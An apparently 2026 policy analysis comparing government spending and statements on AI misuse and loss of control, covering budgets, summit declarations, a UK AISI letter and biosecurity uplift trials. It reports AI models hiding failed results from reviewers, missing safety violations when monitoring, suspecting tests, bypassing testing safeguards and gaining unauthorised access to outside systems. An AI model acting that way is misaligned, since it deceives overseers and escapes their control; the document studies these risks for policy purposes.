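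The case is less encouraging as a model for limits on AI development. An American president would want to keep the launch decision even if China automated its own, so neither side has to trust the other. Wider limits, such as any that might follow the British prime minister's call in November 2026 for humans always to keep control of AI, could require states to give up something useful while a rival kept it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis of the UN resolution, already describes rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

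Governments would want proof of compliance with those wider limits, and even the narrow launch rule is hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but a launch system that requires a human decision can look like one that does not. Inspectors would have to examine the software, the hardware and the connections between them to establish that no program could issue a valid launch order on its own. They would have to return after every significant update, since a small change could remove the human step.

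They would also need evidence that a human had made a real decision, including how much time the leader had, whether the leader had access to independent information, and how often officers in drills rejected a false warning. A rival could learn from these details how to deceive or disable the system, so nuclear-armed states have strong reasons not to share them.

Nuclear powers have resisted preparatory work even on verifying disarmament, a more familiar task. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific and technical experts to study it. Russia opposed the group, arguing that states should first know what a future treaty would require. The United States said it supported better verification but voted against the group because of its cost.

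Less intrusive measures are available. The UN resolution asks nuclear-weapon states to tell international forums, voluntarily and without endangering national security, how they put human control into practice. Governments could also agree on a definition of human control, which would meet one of Russia's objections, or publish how they train officers to question a machine's warning. Rivals could then compare one another's promises, though they would still have to trust that those promises were being kept.

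## How much governments spend on misuse defences and on alignment research

By a rough estimate, the United States and Britain spend about 110 times as much on biodefence and cyber defence as on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend and to check that they do. Most of that defence spending would exist even without chatbots. If only work on AI itself is counted, spending on misuse defences and spending on alignment research are nearly equal, and both are small.

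### The main public budgets

Governments rarely publish a single budget line for either risk, so any comparison has to combine programmes of different ages and lengths. Three health programmes account for much of US biodefence spending. For fiscal 2024, Congress gave $1.015 billion to BARDA, which develops vaccines and drugs against attacks and outbreaks; $825 million to Project BioShield, which buys them when there is no commercial market; and $980 million to the national stockpile. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had a budget of about $3 billion before recent cuts, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Britain's 2022 cyber strategy included £2.6 billion over three years, part of it to replace old government computers.

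The largest public funders of alignment research are British. AISI runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project, which had reached £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning, through a programme partly funded by the charity Open Philanthropy. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also funds work on reliable AI but has no separate budget line for alignment.

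| Programme and year | Misuse | Alignment research | Mixed | What the money buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical biodefence, fiscal 2024 | $2.8 billion | | | Vaccines, drugs and stockpiles | Congress |
| CISA, before recent cuts | About $3 billion | | | Defence of civilian networks | Government Executive |
| UK cyber strategy, 2022–2025 | £2.6 billion over three years | | | Cyber defence and newer computers | UK government |
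| Alignment Project, 2026 | | £27 million in total | | Research grants | AISI |
| Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | | £59 million in total | | Research on provable limits | ARIA |
| Safe machine learning, 2023 | | $10.9 million in total | | University research | NSF |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | | | $10–11 million | Model tests and standards | NIST |
| AISI, 2026 | | | About $80 million | Model tests, research and grants | ABC News |
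| UK Budget, 2026 | | | £500 million | Model tests, cyber defence and protection of public services | Prime Minister's Office |
| EU technical assistance on AI safety, 2025 | | | €9 million in total | Ways to evaluate several risks | European Commission |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, 2022 | | | S$50 million in total | Research on trustworthy technology | Singapore's government |

The European and Asian spending is hard to classify. The European Commission split its €9 million among several subjects, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Singapore created its Digital Trust Centre before ChatGPT existed and later made it the country's AI safety institute, but the centre also works on privacy.

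### What CAISI's money is for

CAISI is the American body best placed to study both risks, but its budget is small. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited the same amounts in April, when it joined universities, companies and other advocacy groups in a letter asking House appropriators to increase the funding.

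The administration wants CAISI to grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, lists a CAISI budget of $11.0 million at the time and a request of $28.0 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a total of $27 million. The higher figure seems to include a $0.9 million inflation adjustment for NIST's AI work as a whole.

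Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models to find their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request names cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models as subjects but does not mention misalignment or loss of control.

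The increase would also create 34 posts at NIST, including two for senior specialists in cyber offence and five for scientists who evaluate AI. No job title mentions alignment, but none mentions biology either, and the five new "AI research scientists" could work on almost anything. So the titles are weaker evidence of CAISI's priorities than the subjects in the request.

NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the extra money, and four without it. That forecast now looks optimistic, because CAISI has stopped publishing its test results.

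NIST requested an increase only for its AI programme. Its cybersecurity and privacy budget would fall from $88.0 million to $85.0 million, and its biotechnology budget from $57.4 million to $38.0 million. The administration proposed these cuts in April, seven months before it gave NIST the job of setting standards for DNA screening. If Congress accepted the cuts, NIST would do that job with a much smaller biotechnology budget.

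### What Congress has done

Several members of Congress want to give CAISI much more money. A draft bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI could also charge fees to large AI developers and their independent auditors. The bill would require it to license those auditors, write voluntary security guidelines and test models. The $100 million would exceed AISI's current budget, but much of it would go on supervising audits and setting standards.

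A narrower bill has advanced further. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, which would put CAISI into law with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he could not yet say how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure.

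Two amendments that did pass are more relevant to loss of control. The House Science Committee added research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and told CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. In July, Obernolte and others introduced a separate bill on audits and incident reports for advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

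Authorised money becomes available only when Congress passes an appropriations act, and it had not passed one for NIST for fiscal 2027 by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). That version would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested, according to Gates and Szakal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and NSF in general terms.

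Agencies are funded by a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's funding, so CAISI probably still has about $10 million a year. The request would more than double that amount, and the bills would provide even more.

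### Cyber defence can shrink too

The same budget request would cut about $707 million from CISA, a fraction of the cyber budget but roughly 25 times what the administration wants to give CAISI.

Governments don't protect every budget for misuse defences. The White House accused CISA of censorship and mismanagement and called its support for state and local cyber security "duplicative". It proposed closing the office that works with the companies and local governments running much of the country's infrastructure. Two months later, Trump's June order told agencies to strengthen local cyber defences without new money.

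CISA has defenders in Congress. The year before, the White House sought to cut about $490 million, or 16% of the agency's budget. Resistance in Congress brought the proposed cuts closer to a range of $130 million to $300 million, according to Government Executive. Even the low end of that range is more than ten times CAISI's current budget. Supporters of an established agency can point to the programmes, staff and local partners it would lose, whereas CAISI's supporters are asking for work that mostly does not exist yet.

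### A narrow and a broad ratio

A narrow ratio compares spending on AI-specific misuse work with spending on alignment research. Estimating it takes some guesswork because AISI, the largest body involved, works on both. This estimate assumes that half of AISI's $80 million goes to each side and that its alignment grants come out of the alignment half. It counts all of CAISI's $10 million as misuse work, based on the subjects in its budget request. Safeguarded AI adds about $19 million a year to the alignment side if it runs for four years and a pound is worth $1.30. The NSF awards add about $4 million a year if they last three years.

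That makes $50 million a year for misuse defences and $63 million for alignment research, a ratio of 0.8 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on how AISI's budget is split. It would be about 0.4 to 1 if a quarter of that budget went to misuse defences, and about 1.6 to 1 if three quarters did.

A broad ratio also includes the American biodefence programmes, CISA, and a third of the money for Britain's three-year cyber strategy as misuse spending. This raises misuse spending to about $7 billion a year, while alignment spending stays at $63 million.

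| Comparison | Misuse per year | Alignment research per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $50 million | $63 million | 0.8 to 1 |
| Narrow, United States only | $10 million | $4 million | 3 to 1 |
| Broad | $7.0 billion | $63 million | 110 to 1 |
| Broad, with the Pentagon's cyber budget | $21.5 billion | $63 million | 340 to 1 |

The ratios differ so much because most biodefence and cyber defence has nothing to do with AI. The United States expanded its biodefence after the attacks of 2001, and its stockpile would be useful against anthrax whether or not the attacker had used AI. CISA would still have to deal with criminals and foreign spies if AI progress stopped. The broad ratio therefore measures how well governments have prepared for biological and cyber attacks in general, and the narrow one is a better guide to how they have responded to AI.

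The broad ratio between the two kinds of spending still matters, because governments are not equally prepared for the two risks. If an AI model helped someone start an outbreak, the government could use existing laboratories, vaccines and experienced staff, but it has no comparable reserve for a system that evades its developer's control. A government that feared both risks equally would still not necessarily spend the same on each, because it has to manufacture vaccines and replace them when they expire, while an alignment project may need only a few researchers and some computing time.

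The narrow ratio is nearly equal mainly because Britain provides about $59 million of the $63 million for alignment research. In the United States alone, misuse defences receive almost three times as much as alignment research, and the ratio would exceed 7 to 1 if Congress gave CAISI the full $27 million while NSF's awards stayed the same. The American figure is uncertain, though, because it relies on one set of NSF awards from 2023 and omits whatever DARPA spends on alignment.

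### Secret and bundled budgets

Secret spending could change any of these ratios. The United States does not publish a detailed breakdown of its intelligence budget. More of the hidden money probably goes to misuse defences than to alignment research, since intelligence agencies watch for foreign hackers and weapons programmes. They could also be studying whether AI systems might escape human control, and outsiders would not know. The Pentagon requested a total of $14.5 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2025, but this pays for offensive operations as well as defence, so including it in the broad ratio exaggerates how much the country spends on protection.

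Britain's 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This was on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement does not break the £500 million down by purpose or specify how many years it covers.

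If half of the £500 million went to AI-specific work on misuse over three years, the narrow ratio would rise from 0.8 to about 2.5. If that half went to tests for loss of control instead, and those tests counted as alignment research, the ratio would fall to about 0.3. Britain could therefore look mainly concerned with either risk, depending on what this one unexplained sum is for. The Prime Minister's Office published the figure in an announcement about keeping humans in control of AI. However, the announcement followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and any money spent protecting councils from hackers would not be spending on alignment research.

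### Research that serves both purposes

Even a clearer breakdown would not put all spending in one category or the other, because some research reduces both risks. Interpretability might reveal that a model is pursuing a hidden aim, or that it has recognised a request for help with a weapon and is about to comply. Better security around a model's files makes it harder for a spy to steal them and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Training a model to reliably refuse dangerous requests is both a defence against misuse and alignment research, since it makes the model behave as its developer intends.

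One way to classify such work is to ask whether it would still be worth funding if one of the risks disappeared. The government would still want anthrax vaccines if AI systems never misbehaved, so those belong with misuse. ARIA would still have reason to seek provable limits on AI if every user had good intentions, so Safeguarded AI belongs with alignment. Interpretability would be worth funding in either case. Counting it in full on both sides would overstate total spending, so it is better to keep it in the mixed column, or to divide it and show how much the result depends on the division.

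CAISI's budget request focuses on hackers and weapons, but the work might also help against loss of control. If CAISI learned to bring out dangerous abilities that a model does not normally show, it could use the same skill to look for deception. Someone would still have to design and run those tests, and the request includes no money specifically for that.

### Whether private money excuses the state

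Companies and charities probably spend more on alignment research than governments do. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals, about two thirds of the yearly public total estimated above. AI companies do not publish comparable figures, but a company that employed 100 alignment researchers at a cost of $1 million each a year, including computing, would spend more than the public total.

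There is a reasonable case for leaving alignment research to AI companies. They have the most advanced models, the computing power and many of the best researchers, and they gain part of the benefit. For example, alignment researchers helped to develop training on human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful to customers. Government funding for such research might simply save the companies money.

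The case is weaker where research would not help a company sell its product. A company has little reason to pay for methods that mostly benefit its competitors, or to publish evidence that its own model is unsafe. Its priorities can also change quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

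Governments usually fund biodefence and cyber security even when companies also spend money on them. Drug companies spend far more on research than BARDA does, but they have little reason to make a smallpox vaccine that nobody may ever need, so the government buys it. Banks pay for their own security, and CISA still warns them about attacks. The same reasoning supports public money for alignment research that companies neglect and for independent checks on the research they do, though it does not show that governments should match what companies spend.

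Independent research also needs access to computing power. Obernolte warned that advanced AI research might end up only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call, and the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to put into law a national programme that gives academics computing power and data. For fiscal 2027, however, the administration requested $4.0 billion for NSF, which pays for much of American university research in computer science. That is $4.8 billion less than Congress provided for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

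## What officials say about loss of control, and what that shows about their beliefs

Governments have acknowledged loss of control in international statements since 2023. Their wording became more precise in 2024, but the subject nearly disappeared from the summits of 2025 and early 2026. It returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. These statements show that governments know about the risk. They are weaker evidence that governments fear it, because the speakers gave up very little by making most of them.

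### The summit declarations

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, Britain, China and 25 other countries signed its declaration, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and later encourages developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". "Issues of control" is vague enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores a setting and a system that nobody can shut down, which probably made it easier for 28 governments to accept. The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields that especially worried them.

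The most exact wording came from the Seoul summit of May 2024, where ministers listed an AI system's ability to evade human oversight among the severe risks, alongside help with chemical or biological weapons. Their examples of how a system might do this were manipulation, deception and autonomous replication, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed, but China is not among the governments listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

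The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that did not name loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the text said too little about national security and about how global governance would work in practice. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits, which discussed security and trustworthiness only in general terms.

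| Text | Who accepted it | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US, Britain and China | "Issues of control", paired with misuse |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Evading human oversight, with examples |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | Not named |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | Not named |
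| Leaders' call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, without the US, Britain and China | AI must stay under human control |

A likely reason loss of control faded from the summit declarations is that the hosts changed. Britain had made safety the theme of the first summit and co-hosted the second, while France and India wanted to talk about investment and access. The evidence had not weakened. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control at length, came out days before the Paris summit. Many of the same governments signed both the earlier and later declarations, so a declaration may reflect the host's priorities more than the signatories' beliefs.

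The September 2026 text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came from outside the summit series. The leaders of Norway and Finland were listed first among its signatories. The signatories cited AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and called for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain capabilities. This goes well beyond Bletchley, although the signatories asked UN members only to "explore" creating the institution.

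### What American and Chinese leaders have said

American officials have tended to describe catastrophic risk as the result of people misusing AI. In a London speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons as examples of threats to humanity's existence. She argued that everyday harms, such as a faulty algorithm ending someone's health cover, also deserved the word "existential". She did not discuss systems escaping control, although her government signed a declaration that did.

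Her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His speech left out loss of control, but he discussed it when asked in an interview with *The New York Times* three months later. He said that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers. When the interviewer asked whether the United States might pause development, he replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too.

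The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 proposes a research programme on interpretability and AI control, mainly because armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Trump's own remarks are hard to reconcile with that plan. In September 2026, the month he asked companies to police themselves, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

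Chinese leaders talk more freely about controlling AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI always to remain under human control, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. But in Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often also means free of dependence on foreign suppliers, and a one-party state has other reasons to want control over software that talks to its citizens. Xi may well be worried about AI systems that resist their operators, but these statements alone are not enough to establish that.

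### The AISI letter of November 2026

The fullest official warning so far came from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, who sent a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which his office published the next day, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal (2026) quotes the passage in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

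The word "consistently" is important there, because a model that behaved as intended 999 times out of 1,000 would still fit the description. That failure rate may be tolerable in a chatbot whose answers people read. It is more worrying in a system that carries out thousands of steps unsupervised, and even more so if that system is helping to build the next model.

AI companies are already moving in that direction. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting pay in shares. These figures measure how much work AI does, which is not quite the same as how much it does unsupervised. The directors were concerned that development could speed up and pass to AI systems while people became less able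 to monitor those systems.

They supported this with tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal also reports. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour. This matters because people cannot read everything that AI agents do, so developers increasingly rely on one model to check another. In 85% of runs, the model also suspected that it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests.

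The letter also covers hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, or growing more than five times a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. This trend is relevant to both misuse and loss of control.

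The directors' main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Saying that evidence of safety is missing does not amount to forecasting that loss of control will happen.

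### Burnham's response

On November 30 Burnham read the conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, and said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out the same day:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
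3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is about loss of control and the fourth is partly about misuse. The other two would help with both. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt all four as a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. AISI is to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on December 14 and 15, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies.

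Most of the domestic measures he announced alongside the compact are about cyber defence. A suspected AI-enabled attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline the week before.

| Domestic measure | Subject |
|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair | AI's opportunities and safety in general |
| Investigation into the cause of the DWP attack | Cyber defence |
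| Expert-led review of the attack's lessons for government | Cyber defence |
| Review of every department's defences | Cyber defence |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Cyber defence |
| Amendment promising a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on December 9 | Cyber defence |
| New money in the Budget | Model tests, cyber defence and protection of public services |

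The cyber measures are also firmer. Under the bill, providers of essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that neglected security would face tougher fines. Burnham asked AI developers to be transparent and to report incidents quickly, but set no deadline or penalty. If an AI agent escaped and broke into a hospital's systems, the bill would require the hospital to report the attack, while the agent's developer would only have been asked to cooperate.

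### Sincerity, courtesy and silence

Burnham may believe what he said. British ministers from both main parties have raised loss of control over several years. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who convened the Bletchley summit, said in October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, wrote in a 2025 letter to Parliament about AISI that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Ministers kept raising the subject after the government changed, so it is less likely to be one politician's tactic.

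Burnham's statement is also a bid for leadership. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. If the G20 adopted standards that AISI had written, the institute would gain influence that the law does not give it. The compact already had a name and four principles one day after the letter was dated, so Burnham's office had probably been preparing it for some time. The warning may still be sincere, since a government can believe in a risk and also see an advantage in leading the response.

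Diplomatic courtesy explains other statements better. A government attending a summit has little reason to spoil the host's announcement by objecting to a phrase that commits it to nothing. For many of the 28 countries at Bletchley, refusing to sign the declaration would have been harder to explain than signing it.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. An official who never mentions loss of control may think it is nonsense or may never have heard a good account of it. Officials may also be addressing the risk in secret, since the unpublished American testing framework that Hiscott and colleagues discuss may include tests for loss of control.

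Officials may also worry about looking foolish. Sunak added in 2023 that people should not lose sleep over this risk, and Burnham told the committee that it was "not all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. Politicians do not usually add such reassurances when they talk about hackers. Someone who has left government may have less to fear. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, called in September 2026 for a treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

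### Applying the costly-signal test

A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it believed what it said, because the act requires it to spend money, give up power or move more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of governments seriously fear loss of control. If 95% of those governments would sign a general declaration, and so would 80% of the others, a signature raises the probability that a government is fearful only to about 34%. If 40% of fearful governments would send a particular costly signal, but only 5% of the others would, sending it raises the probability to about 77%. Not sending it lowers the probability only to about 21%, so inaction is much weaker evidence than action.

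The Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence of what its signatories believed, because it bound nobody and they gave up neither money nor authority by signing it. Britain later spent substantial sums on AISI, which is better evidence of the British government's beliefs. China and the United States signed the same wording, so it reveals almost nothing about how their views differed.

The September 2026 call proposes demanding measures, but most of the burden would fall on people other than its signatories. Mandatory testing would mainly affect companies in the United States and China, and neither country was on the list of signatories on September 21. Leaders in Iceland or Kenya could support it without slowing any developer of their own. This does not show that they were insincere, because a small country can make few sacrifices that would affect frontier AI. Willingness to make sacrifices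 is a better test of belief for governments that have something to lose.

Burnham's statement was somewhat riskier politically. He made AI the main goal of Britain's G20 year, contradicted the American president's public position, and published a letter that his critics can quote if he does little. Failure to agree on a compact would be embarrassing. But he has not yet limited what any developer may do, given AISI legal power over companies, or set aside a specific sum for preventing loss of control. Any of those steps would be much stronger evidence that he takes the risk seriously, especially a rule that delayed the release of a popular model in Britain.

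By comparison, the American government made a real sacrifice in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, yet it had said very little about loss of control. Britain sounds far more worried about advanced AI than the United States, but the difference is less clear from what each government has given up. Hacking, however, seems to have been the main American concern.

### Asking policymakers directly

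Surveys could avoid some of these problems, because an official who answers anonymously does not have to please a host or protect a reputation. But few surveys of policymakers have asked directly about loss of control. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials do not set national policy on frontier models, and both surveys came before the incidents of 2026.

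The evidence on national legislators comes largely from campaigners. ControlAI, a British group that wants binding rules on the most powerful systems, briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025 and reported that very few were up to date on AI risk. By December 2025 more than 100 members, fewer than one in ten of those in Westminster and the devolved legislatures, had signed its statement describing superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security. These figures cannot show what a typical member thinks, because ControlAI chose the wording and legislators chose whether to take part. They do suggest that lack of knowledge is part of the reason legislators say little about the risk, and that some will speak publicly about it once someone has explained it.

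Legislators' questions to ministers also offer some evidence of what officials believe. In a letter published by UK Parliament after the break-in at Hugging Face, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the British government how confident it was in developers' safety tests and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The chair also asked what companies had to report about such incidents and whether those requirements were adequate. Such questions are easy to ask, but they are specific enough that a minister's answers have to reveal more than a summit declaration does.

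## The view that misuse has been demonstrated and loss of control has not

The simplest explanation for the gap is that governments have better evidence about misuse. Researchers can measure how much an AI model helps a novice with a dangerous task, and hackers have already used AI in real attacks, but no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control. On this view, governments are right to put misuse first. The evidence on hacking supports this view well, but the evidence on biology is much more mixed.

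### The case for spending where harm can be measured

Uuk and colleagues point out that a society that tried to prevent every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. Officials can use measurements to choose which risks to spend public money on and to check whether the spending worked. If an AI model raises novices' success at a dangerous task from 10% to 30%, and new safeguards bring it back down to 12%, the safeguards have evidently helped. A ministry that pays for work to prevent loss of control has no comparable figure to report.

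Acting early has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Someone can accept that loss of control is possible and still want to wait. They may expect rules written for a danger nobody has observed to address the wrong thing, and think a state should have good evidence before it makes companies pay for precautions.

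### How an uplift trial works

The main tool for measuring misuse is the uplift trial, which borrows its design from medicine. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers also use the word for beneficial gains, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A typical trial goes like this:

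1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and decide in advance what will count as success.
2. They randomly give some participants AI and the internet, and the others only the internet.
3. Everyone attempts the same task, and judges who don't know who had AI score the results.
4. The researchers compare the groups. If 30% of the AI users succeed and 10% of the others do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or threefold.

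The internet-only group is essential because without it, a model that gives expert answers would look dangerous even if people could have found the same information with a search engine. For safety, trials use harmless materials or stop at a written plan, so they measure only parts of an attack.

### What the biological trials found

The early trials were small. RAND, an American research organisation, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with internet access alone and others with internet access plus AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The AI models dated from summer 2023.

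By July 2025 only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had run a human uplift trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some could use a version of Claude without safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude users did notably better and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

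Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect so far on computer-based work. They gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher still on their own, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

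None of those tasks took place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI assistance that did, run by the non-profit Active Site. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%).

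This null result surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

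But the trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from a 75% cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. AI users also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

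*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI helps more with analysis than with manual work, which may explain the contrast between the two trials. Consistent with this, the UK's AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a workable protocol is still much easier than carrying it out.

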